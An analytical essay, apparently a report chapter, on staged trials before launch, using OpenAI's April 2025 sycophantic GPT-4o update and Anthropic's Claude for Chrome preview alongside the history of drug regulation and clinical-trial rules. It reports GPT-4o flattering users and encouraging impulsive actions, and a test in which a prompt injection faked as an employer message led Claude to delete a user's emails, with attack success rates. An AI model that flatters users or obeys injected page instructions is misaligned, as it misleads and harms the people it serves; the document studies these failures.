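### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial can also miss a fault that affects a large share of its participants. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users. OpenAI published an account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

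The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several measures and adjusting the models towards higher scores. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The earlier bundling calculation assumed that changes go wrong independently, which was apparently not true here.

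Before the launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's laboratory tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users in the test liked the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that these users were also more likely to come back to it every day.

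According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a somewhat different account, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to a few people's impressions.

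The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and some soon complained that it was praising them absurdly. OpenAI found that it was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

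More participants would only have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much people liked the model, and people did like it. The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both relied on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would do well on both. In the two-step model, the chance of detecting this fault was close to zero, and the trial may have been worse than useless, because OpenAI gave its results more weight than the experts' doubts.

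OpenAI had better measures available. A month earlier, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a trial of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up worse on all four.

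That result has weaknesses. People chose how long to chat, so something else may explain the difference, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while some people in the newspaper's investigation had spent many hours a day with ChatGPT. Still, a trial with fewer than 1,000 people can include questions about dependence if its designers think of them. OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process.

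No outside review delayed or discouraged the A/B test, so fixed approval costs cannot explain why it failed. An outside reviewer might have asked how OpenAI would detect sycophancy, which its published model guidelines already discouraged. Or the reviewer might have accepted the user ratings, as OpenAI did.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and hands-on testing, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would comment on some updates before launch. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by year's end, so the company was still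 pursuing a measure much like the one it had mistakenly relied on in April.

### When a trial can be undone

A trial is reversible if the sponsor can stop it and largely undo its effects, which depends mainly on what has left the sponsor's control. OpenAI could withdraw the update because ChatGPT runs on the company's own servers.

| What people received | What the sponsor can do afterwards | What remains |
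|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model | Cut off access or restore an older version | Effects on people who have used it |
| Model weights | Stop offering the download | Every copy already made |
| Details of a software flaw that the model found | Help to fix the flaw | Risk to every machine without the fix |
| Text, code or images | Ask people to delete them | Saved copies, including any that others use to train new models |
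| An agent that acts for the user | Restore some files or cancel some orders | Sent messages, leaked data and lost money |

A small trial can be harder to undo than a large launch. If a developer gives model weights to 500 researchers and one of them posts a copy online, the release can't be undone. A hosted launch to 50 million people is much easier to withdraw. Limited previews, including those that governments have asked for, restrict who can misuse a model at first, but ending a preview doesn't erase what participants have learned from it, such as a flaw in a piece of software.

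Reverting an update also helps only if the earlier version is better. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI withdrew the version that users were mocking within days, but the less obvious problem lasted for months. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived in August.

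Some harm had already happened by then. The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. With hundreds of millions of users, some crises would have occurred anyway, and the cases were not confined to the April update. But where a chatbot contributed, restoring an older model could not undo the harm. It also did not settle the company's legal position. OpenAI has since reported that a court combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

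Withdrawing a product can itself cause harm. When GPT-5 replaced the warmer model, some users felt they had lost a friend, and by mid-October OpenAI was offering a choice of friendlier personalities again. Fang and colleagues measured distress at separation from the chatbot as one sign of dependence. A longer trial of such a product can reveal more about dependence, but it may also be harder to end.

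The speed of the April withdrawal is also an argument against running small trials of hosted products. Within three days of starting the rollout, OpenAI had learned from the public what its A/B test had missed, much as Guerreiro and colleagues' model of a reversible release would suggest. But the flattery was easy to see and funny enough to share, and a launch is a poor way to discover faults that users enjoy or never notice.

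### Anthropic's browser preview

Anthropic took smaller steps with a product whose mistakes are harder to undo. On August 26, 2025, it gave 1,000 subscribers a Chrome extension that lets its model Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the main danger as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them. In one internal test, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking because of a message faked to look like it came from an employer.

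Anthropic had already tried 123 such attacks in the laboratory. They succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released at all. Anthropic argued for the trial on the grounds that internal tests could not reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make or the attacks they face. It looked for trusted users without safety-critical systems, blocked financial sites and had Claude ask permission before making purchases or taking other risky actions.

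Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record that access later widened to 10,000 users on September 16, the rest of the waiting list on September 29, all Max subscribers on November 24 and all paying subscribers on December 18. By November, Anthropic was testing the extension against an automated attacker that got 100 attempts in each setting. With the old safeguards, attacks on the model Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7 percent of the time. New safeguards reduced this to 2.0 percent, and the newer model Opus 4.5 to 1.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from the safeguards.

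Those percentages depend heavily on the attacks. In August 2026, when the extension became generally available, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack in the original test still worked against its newest models, so the company switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. These succeeded 16.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 with its November 2025 safeguards. With the latest safeguards, they succeeded 0.3 percent of the time against one of the newest models and never against the others.

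These are all laboratory results. Anthropic says that monitoring real use contributed to the library of attacks it uses to train Claude, but it did not announce how many of the first 1,000 users met an attack or lost anything. If none did, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below about 1 in 330, but that limit would apply only to trusted users who had agreed to be careful. It is also unclear how many of the improvements Anthropic would have made without the trial, since its staff and hired testers were finding new attacks throughout.

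## Drug approval and the drug lag

Anthropic set the limits of its own browser trial. American drug companies once had the same freedom, because a 1938 federal law required them to get approval before selling a new drug but not before testing it on patients. To sell a drug, a company had to show the FDA that it was safe. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

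The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 ended this arrangement, as Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) describe in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Before giving it to people, they had to file an investigational application with animal test results and a plan for the human tests. The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. The average approval time for a new drug rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 on.

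In the two-step model, the amendments raised the cost of review at both steps and removed the option of launching directly. A company that finds trials too expensive cannot legally launch without them, however confident it is in the drug. The history of drug regulation can therefore show companies abandoning products or running larger trials, but not switching to direct launches.

### Thalidomide before approval

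Congress passed the amendments after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mainly outside the United States. The American company Richardson-Merrell had applied to sell it as Kevadon, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the evidence and kept it off the market for more than a year. In November 1961, German reports linked the drug to the birth defects.

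By then the company had given the drug to American doctors for "investigational" use. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Earlier estimates put the number of doctors at about 100, according to Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*.

In The Diane Rehm Show's *Thalidomide and FDA* (2010), the journalist Gardiner Harris explained that companies in the thalidomide era usually tested drugs by sending experimental pills to doctors across the country and asking them to try the pills on patients and report back. HuffPost describes one obstetrician who received 109,000 thalidomide tablets. His secretary often left them for patients in envelopes in a mailbox outside his office, and he later claimed to have no records.

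The distribution was as large as a launch but had almost none of the features that make a field trial informative. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of them later reported babies with deformities. At that rate, following 35 pregnancies to birth, about a sixth of the total, would have given the company a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one affected baby. Limb defects of this kind are otherwise so rare that even one or two might have caused alarm, but the company learned of the danger from Germany instead.

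The trial was also hard to undo. In December 1961 the company wrote to doctors telling them not to give the drug to pregnant women. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts that the company did not withdraw its application to sell the drug. Nobody knew how much each doctor had used, so the number of tablets left was unknown.

Starting a trial in 1960 required no application, so the fixed approval cost of a small, careful trial was zero. Richardson-Merrell still ran a huge, careless one. Low approval costs make good trials feasible, but they don't give a company a reason to keep records.

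Critics of the amendments draw a different lesson. An article in Regulation (2024), a Cato Institute magazine, argued that the new law would have done little or nothing to prevent the disaster, and that it caused more deaths by keeping good drugs off the market. The criticism is fair for the proof-of-efficacy requirement, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and the older safety rule had already kept it out of American pharmacies. It is weaker for the investigational application, which would have given the FDA a chance to ask why a trial needed 1,200 doctors, though it is less certain that the agency would also have asked about pregnancy.

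### New drugs and the money spent on them

In a 1973 article, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the amendments. Stanford University course notes reproduce his count of new chemical entities, or drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a model to data from 1948 to 1962. He assumed that companies develop new drugs in response to demand, which he measured partly by the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a summary of the case against the agency, reports that the model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the amendments.

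The FDA at first replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Peltzman had anticipated a version of this objection and checked the ratings of three groups of medical experts, who judged fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective both before and after the law. But when the agency re-examined the roughly 3,400 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it rejected about 1,050 as ineffective, though many of those were combinations or new versions of older drugs, which Peltzman's main count left out. The share of drug sales going to recently introduced chemicals also fell, from 20 percent in 1957–1961 to 5.5 percent in 1967–1971, which would be surprising if only useless drugs had disappeared.

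The timing of the decline is a bigger problem for Peltzman's argument. The yearly number of new drugs had already fallen well below its 1959 peak when Congress acted, which his averages don't show. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the number of new drugs per research dollar had been falling by about 10 percent a year before 1960, though the estimate is imprecise. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, and better safety science was making tests more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that companies would have tried fewer adventurous drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

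Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from these causes. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties, and thalidomide had harmed British children. Britain set up a committee to review drug safety in 1963 but did not require proof of efficacy until 1971. For each country, the researchers divided the number of drugs that its laboratories discovered and introduced at home by research spending about five years earlier.

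| Period | US drugs per $1 million of research | UK drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If causes common to both countries explain the threefold fall, the American amendments account for the remaining factor of two. A regression gave a similar estimate, on the assumption that American productivity would have declined at the British rate of 15 percent a year without the amendments, and that the amendments caused the rest of the drop after 1962. The rest of the drop was 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, so the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by *e*^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave estimates as low as 1.8. On these estimates, regulation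 accounted for more than a third of the rise in cost.

This is better evidence than Peltzman's, and some of its biases work against the critics' case. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the stricter American rules probably reduced British productivity too. When Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its productivity fell faster than America's. But the British figures include only two years before 1962. Part of the immediate American drop was also due to delay, because lengthening a review from 7 to 27 months postpones approvals even if companies abandon no drugs. That delay would not explain why productivity was lower still in the late 1960s.

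The share of drugs tested on people that reached the market also fell, from about one in three in the 1950s to fewer than one in ten by the 1970s. Companies may have been giving up on good drugs because the remaining tests were too expensive, or the tests may have become better at finding bad ones. It is impossible to tell which from approval counts.

### Britain's lead and the beta-blocker case

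In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the pharmacologist William Wardell measured the drug lag by comparing the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many came to Britain first. *The drug lag* (1989) found that the gap lasted. From 1977 to 1987, Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41.

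Earlier access to new drugs also brought British patients more harm from them. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, argue that British regulation after thalidomide was reluctant and placed considerable trust in the industry. If they are right, the lag shows how far the United States was from a lenient system, not necessarily from the best one.

The most frequently cited example of the lag's harm is practolol, a beta-blocker, which is a type of drug that reduces the heart's workload. In *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it "optimally" in heart attack patients. Later critics often repeat the number.

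Practolol is an odd choice because by 1974, four years after it went on sale in Britain, doctors had recognised that it could cause a new and serious illness affecting the skin, the eyes and the lining of the abdomen. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament, careful animal studies had not predicted the danger. Britain had already restricted the drug to hospital patients with certain life-threatening conditions, and the tablets left the market in 1976. By November 1977 the authorities had about 1,620 reports of suspected reactions, including 25 deaths, though practolol did not necessarily cause all of them (Hansard, 1978).

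Practolol's toxicity does not refute Wardell, who knew about it when he made his estimate. A large trial had found significantly fewer deaths among heart attack patients taking the drug, and 25 deaths over several years is very few beside the 10,000 lives a year he estimated it could save. But almost all of the benefit in that trial was in patients whose attack had damaged the front of the heart. The 10,000 is also a projection of what ideal use might achieve.

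Critics of the FDA have a stronger case with other beta-blockers. They date the first evidence that such drugs protect heart attack survivors to 1974, and the agency approved timolol for this purpose only in 1981. However, the 1,884-patient Norwegian trial that established timolol's benefit was not published until April 1981, so most of the wait for timolol was for a large trial rather than for FDA review.

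The FDA may still have delayed such trials. According to Wardell, the drug company Squibb wanted to test in 1969 whether aspirin prevented further heart attacks, but gave up because the agency repeatedly demanded more data and animal studies. Five years later the government began its own $16 million trial of the same question. That trial found no reduction in deaths, although later trials taken together showed a benefit.

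Wardell pointed out that a drug could go almost overnight from controlled studies of a few hundred or a few thousand patients to use by several million in its first year on sale. A staged release would have given a better chance of detecting practolol's rare effects while relatively few people were taking it. American regulators were able to wait and learn from Britain's experience.

### Faster review since 1992

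Congress tried to shorten the delay with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay for more FDA reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It later promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within 10 months, or 6 months for urgent ones. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By the 2000s, the United States was approving most new drugs before Europe.

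A company pays the fee when it applies to sell a drug, not when it starts a trial. In the 2026 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. In the two-step model, the fee is a charge on the launch, so by itself it gives a company no reason to skip a trial. The shorter wait lowers the cost of a launch, and for many drugs it is worth far more than the fee.

Deadlines may have made reviewers careless. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received the agency's most severe warning. After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the figures to 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between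 FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change them noticeably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern over a longer period. The researchers suggested that reviewers facing a deadline might spend too little time on labels and plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the analysis contained clear errors and left out other likely causes. When they corrected for both, the pattern was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had a reason to defend the agency, but the doubt is reasonable because the sample included so few dangerous drugs.

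Approval can be fast even when trials are large. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, and the trial of the first vaccine the FDA authorised had more than 40,000 participants. Companies and regulators saved much of the time by doing steps in parallel that they normally do in sequence.

A more recent attempt at very fast review has stalled. The FDA's national priority vouchers promised some companies a decision within one or two months, but Liu (2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the pilot (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). The same day, Bilodeau (2026) reported that the agency was still short of staff after a mass departure in 2025 (*The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), which makes review deadlines harder to meet.

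### The number, length and size of trials

The evidence so far concerns finished drugs. Wardell's research group came closer to counting trials by collecting industry data on every new chemical that American companies first tested on people between 1963 and 1976. The yearly number had generally declined since 1964, and fell by perhaps 40 percent between 1974 and 1976 alone. Companies ran 10 percent of these first tests abroad through 1969, but the share may have been as high as 45 percent by the late 1970s.

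Both trends fit the claim about fixed approval costs, though the second also means that part of the American decline was work moving elsewhere rather than disappearing. The data begin after the amendments, so they cannot show the law's initial effect. They also count drugs rather than trials, and one drug may go through two small trials or twenty large ones.

Long trials also use up patent life. Wardell reported that the average patent life remaining at approval fell from 13.8 years in 1966 to 8.9 years in 1977. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examined how this affects what companies choose to study. A trial that measures survival takes longer if patients live longer, so drugs for early-stage cancer need longer trials than drugs for advanced cancer. Companies ran far fewer trials for patients with longer life expectancy, even though those patients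 had more years to gain.

Budish and colleagues attributed this only partly to regulation, since a company would need time to learn whether its drug worked even without a regulator. But the evidence a regulator accepts also affects how much research a disease attracts. Blood cancers, where changes in the blood or bone marrow can serve as early evidence that a drug works, attracted more research than other cancers with similar survival. A reviewer of AI products who required a year of data on emotional dependence could similarly steer developers towards products whose harms appear quickly.

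The number of participants has grown too. According to figures the drug industry often cited in the 1990s, the average application included about 1,600 participants in the late 1970s and about 4,200 in the mid-1990s. The legal standard for efficacy stayed essentially the same throughout, so the text of the 1962 amendments cannot explain the increase.

How the FDA applied the standard explains some of it. The law requires "investigations" in the plural, and Wardell notes that the agency took this to mean at least two successful controlled studies. The agency also demanded more evidence on safety. In 1971 it refused to approve azaribine, a psoriasis drug, because the company had treated only 132 patients. It later approved the drug, which soon left the market because of dangerous blood clots. Since 1994 an international guideline has recommended that about 1,500 people take a drug meant for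 long-term use against a non-life-threatening condition. If none of the 1,500 experiences a particular harm, the rule of three puts the rate of that harm below 1 in 500.

Medicine itself explains much of the rest. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit rises with the inverse square of its size, so a trial of a drug with half the benefit needs four times as many patients. As treatments improve, a new drug often has less room to improve on the old one. When the benefit is very large, the FDA has accepted much less evidence. Wardell describes an antiviral drug that cut deaths from a form of brain inflammation from 70 percent to under 30 percent. The agency approved it on a single study of fifty patients.

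## Permission to start a clinical trial

A drug company accepts the cost of getting a trial approved because it cannot sell the drug without a trial. A hospital doctor who wants to compare two drugs already on sale has no product to launch, so nothing later repays that cost. The EU Clinical Trials Directive raised the cost for both kinds of sponsor when it took effect in 2004. In the two-step model, the directive increased *T*, the charge on the trial, but not the charge on the launch.

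### The European directive of 2004

Under the directive, a sponsor needed a favourable ethical review and a national regulator's authorisation before enrolling anyone. As Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles (2006) explain in *The Clinical Trials Directive*, the sponsor also had to follow Good Clinical Practice, a detailed standard for running and documenting trials, and report changes and results to the regulator. Companies mostly followed that standard already, but many academic researchers did not, and in some countries they had previously only had to notify the regulator. German sponsors rushed to submit notifications under the old system in the months before the new one began there in August 2004, presumably because they expected the new one to cost more.

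The European Commission funded a study of the effects, *Impact on Clinical Research of European Legislation* (European Forum for Good Clinical Practice, 2009), usually known as ICREL. Researchers asked regulators, ethics committees and sponsors to compare 2003 with 2007.

| | Companies | Academic and other non-commercial sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in applications, from regulators' figures | +11% | −25% |
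| Average days from final protocol to first patient | 115 to 152 | 144 to 178 |
| Average staff preparing applications | 1.9 to 3.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Average yearly insurance cost | €103,000 to €489,000 | €37,000 to €44,000 |

The longer delays were statistically significant for both groups, but the fall in academic applications was not, because applications fell steeply in some countries and rose in others. Only 53 of the 590 companies contacted replied, and only 20 of those gave insurance costs for both years. Companies' insurance costs rose partly because insurers replaced group policies with a separate fee for each study, which turned a shared cost into a fixed cost of every trial.

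Regulators took an average of 49 days to decide in 2007, less than before the directive and well within the 60-day limit. The additional delay therefore came from elsewhere, perhaps from preparing documents, negotiating with hospitals or applying separately in several countries. A deadline for regulators does little to shorten these steps.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012) later overstated the increase in the delay. It put the increase at 90 percent, "to 152 days", but going from 115 days to 152 is an increase of 32 percent. The 90 percent figure comes from a separate estimate that gave more weight to small companies, whose delays had grown most.

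The claim about fixed costs also predicts larger trials, but the evidence for this is weak. Companies reported about 30 percent more trials but only 5 percent more participants. Academic sponsors reported 9 percent fewer drug trials and roughly 30 percent more patients in them, as the claim predicts, but their answers varied so much that neither change was significant.

There were some signs that companies were relabelling trials or moving them out of Europe. Companies ran more observational studies, which the directive did not cover, and ICREL suggested that some had redesigned studies to avoid the directive. Makers of generic drugs had reportedly stopped running bioequivalence trials in Europe. These small studies check whether the body absorbs a generic in the same way as the original drug.

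ICREL also found that the academic institutions with the most trials in 2003 had the largest falls, and concluded that the directive had affected them most. But an institution that has an unusually busy year will tend to have a quieter one later, with or without a new law. The researchers warned that their data could not show that the directive had caused any of the changes.

### What was already happening

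Trial numbers in parts of Europe had been falling for years before the directive took effect. In France, they dropped from 1,467 in 1998 to 1,045 in 2005, according to *Early results from a multi-component French public-private partnership initiative to improve participation*, and France did not apply the directive until 2006.

Denmark has the longest record. *Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark* (Berendt, Håkansson and colleagues, 2008) examined applications to the Danish regulator for every other year from 1993 to 2005, plus 2006. Academic applications fell from 147 in 1993 to 86 in 2005, and company applications fell from 262 to 174. Both recovered somewhat in 2006. The decline was steady, with no noticeable break in 2004, so comparing only the first and last years would wrongly attribute to the directive a trend that began a decade earlier.

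The share of Danish academic trials with planned monitoring, in which someone checks the trial's records and conduct, rose from 33 percent in 2003 to 98 percent in 2005, so researchers were not ignoring the new rules. The trials stayed small. The median purely Danish academic trial planned for about 30 participants in most years and 50 in 2005, and the change was not significant.

Berendt and colleagues credited special units at Danish universities, which had been giving academic researchers free help with Good Clinical Practice since the 1990s. The units employed about five people per million inhabitants. Austria had no such system, and at one large university hospital there, academic trials fell by 66 percent after the directive while company trials held steady. One hospital is a weak comparison, but the explanation fits the model, because the Danish units covered part of the fixed cost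 without relaxing the rules.

Later Danish figures are evidence against blaming trial authorisation alone. The Danish Health and Medicines Authority counted 107 academic trials in 2006 and 106 in 2012, while company trials fell from 229 to 153. If the cost of permission had been the main problem, academic sponsors should have dropped out first because they have less money.

In larger countries, academic sponsors often did. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) compared average yearly applications in the three years before and the three years after each country changed its law. The table leaves out Germany, whose earlier figures by type of sponsor are less certain.

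| Country | Academic, before and after | Company, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 592 to 256 | 656 to 576 |
| France | 310 to 247 | 885 to 727 |
| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | 405 to 351 |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | 446 to 556 |
| Italy | 153 to 260 | 433 to 479 |

The 57 percent fall in British academic trials is the best single piece of evidence for the claim. Britain had moved from a light system to full trial authorisation, and the sponsors least able to pay cut back most. But the National Health Service was tightening its own controls on research in the same years, and local hospital bodies were adding approvals. Hartmann thought both had contributed. A trial in several countries also counts once in each, which makes company figures particularly hard to compare.

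Italy applied the same directive and its academic trials rose by 70 percent. The government waived fees for academic sponsors, helped with the cost of drugs and funded independent research through a 5 percent levy on drug companies' promotional budgets. In 2009 it set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions limited the number of trials their staff could start, and academic trials fell for the first time in eight years. This was only one year, but the comparison is cleaner than most because the subsidies were already in place when the insurance requirements were introduced.

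The decline was steeper in some of the smaller cases. Finnish drug trials without a commercial sponsor fell from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010, according to *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007*. Germany's national society for childhood cancer had 33 drug trials to improve existing treatments in 2002 and 2 in 2017. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* reports that the society's clinical registries rose from 1 to 28 over the same period. A registry records how patients fare on the treatment their doctors choose, without a formal trial.

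Those registries are the closest the European evidence comes to a direct launch. Children with cancer still need treatment when nobody runs a trial, so doctors keep using and adjusting it and learn what they can from the records. Other things, including the treatments, may have changed over the fifteen years. Still, *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine* makes a reasonable case that such trials were unusually vulnerable, because they needed many hospitals and had no company backing.

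Many of the trials that did go ahead were still small. Berendt, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials*, followed up 139 Danish academic trials approved in the directive's first three years. The median planned size was 50 participants, and 92 percent of the trials enrolled at least one patient. The researchers could only ask about approved trials, not those that doctors had given up on before applying.

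### The replacement and the Biotech Act

By 2012 the Commission wanted to replace the directive, partly because applications had fallen by 25 percent between 2007 and 2011, though it acknowledged that the directive was not the only cause. The size of the fall also depends on the starting year, and 2007 was the peak. In the EU's register, applications rose from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007, with the directive already in force nearly everywhere. In 2010 there were 4,193, still more than in 2005.

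The new regulation became law in 2014 but did not apply until January 2022, when its shared online system was ready. A sponsor now submits one application for all the EU countries in a trial. The rules are somewhat lighter for low-risk trials of drugs already on sale. The process can take up to 106 days if regulators use all the time allowed for questions. This is longer than the old 60-day limit, but it covers several countries and their ethical reviews at once.

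A study for the European drug industry found that the European Economic Area's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 percent in 2013 to 12 percent in 2023. Most of that period came before the new regulation applied, and a region's share can also fall because the number of trials grows elsewhere.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would shorten the maximum approval time for multinational trials from 106 days to 75. Member states were still working through the details in July 2026, when the Council of the EU's agenda (2026) included a category of "minimal-intervention" trials and a faster-assessment pilot called FAST-EU. EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry association, wants approval times cut further, according to RAPS's *EFPIA pushes for shorter trial approval times in EU Biotech Act*.

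Faster approval may not get patients into trials much sooner. In November, Redacción Médica's *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca* (2026) reported on an industry study that expected the act to speed up approvals but warned that trials could still start slowly in hospitals, which is roughly what happened after 2004. The European Medicines Agency's help for sponsors preparing applications is closer to what worked in Denmark, and it will continue from January 2027, according to the agency's *Clinical trial applications advice pilot becomes permanent* (2026).

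### Lighter rules in Australia, Britain and China

A Council of the EU discussion paper lists typical times from application to authorisation in seven jurisdictions, ranging from 4–6 weeks to 15 weeks. According to the paper, the procedures are not directly comparable. Australia, Britain and China have each tried to shorten the wait in different ways.

| Country | Change | Regulator's time | Other possible causes of growth |
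|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Notification scheme since 1991 | No scientific review for most trials | Tax refunds for small companies |
| United Kingdom | Notification for lower-risk trials since 2023 | 14 days instead of 30 | Clearing of a backlog, faster set-up in hospitals |
| China | Silence counts as consent since 2018 | About 500 days to about 90 | New investment, new rules for generic drugs |

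Most Australian trials need approval from an ethics committee, after which the sponsor notifies the regulator, pays a modest fee and can begin. This is a true notification scheme, because the regulator does not assess the scientific data first. However, the ethics committee has to consider safety and may hire experts to do it, so some of the cost shifts to the ethics review.

Australia has since become a popular place for small foreign companies to test a drug on people for the first time, partly because of speed and partly because of money. A company with a turnover below A$20 million can claim back 43.5 percent of its eligible research spending, even if it makes no profit. That incentive began in 2011, twenty years after the notification scheme, so both were in effect during the recent growth and we can't tell how much each contributed. A trial that an American company runs in Melbourne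 instead of Boston also doesn't add to the number of trials worldwide.

Britain's scheme is narrower. Since October 2023, sponsors of some late-stage trials of well-understood drugs have been able to notify the regulator and get an answer within 14 days. The regulator expected about a fifth of new trial applications to qualify. Wider reforms took effect in April 2026 and wrote a combined regulatory and ethical review into law.

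It will be hard to tell how much the new rules have helped. According to industry figures, the number of commercial trials started in Britain each year fell by 41 percent between 2017 and 2021, and in 2023 the regulator was so far behind that it was missing deadlines. Any recovery from that low point would look like a success for the new rules. The government also set hospitals a target of cutting trial set-up from more than 250 days to 150, which would save far more time than the 16 days saved by notification.

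China changed the most. Since 2018, sponsors there have been able to start testing a new drug if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days. One study of the reforms (Su and colleagues, 2022) found that the average wait for permission had fallen from 501 days to 87. A 30-day route for some innovative drugs began as a pilot in 2024 and was extended nationwide in 2025.

The number of drug trials on China's official register rose from about 2,600 in 2020 to about 4,900 in 2024. A cut of more than 400 days in the wait for permission probably explains some of this growth, since few start-ups can pay their staff through a wait that long. But other changes may also have contributed. Hong Kong's stock exchange opened to biotech companies without revenue in 2018, and China's state insurance scheme began covering new drugs much sooner. A large share of the registered trials are small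 bioequivalence studies, and the government created much of the demand for these by requiring makers of older generics to prove that their products matched the originals.

### Most trials are still small

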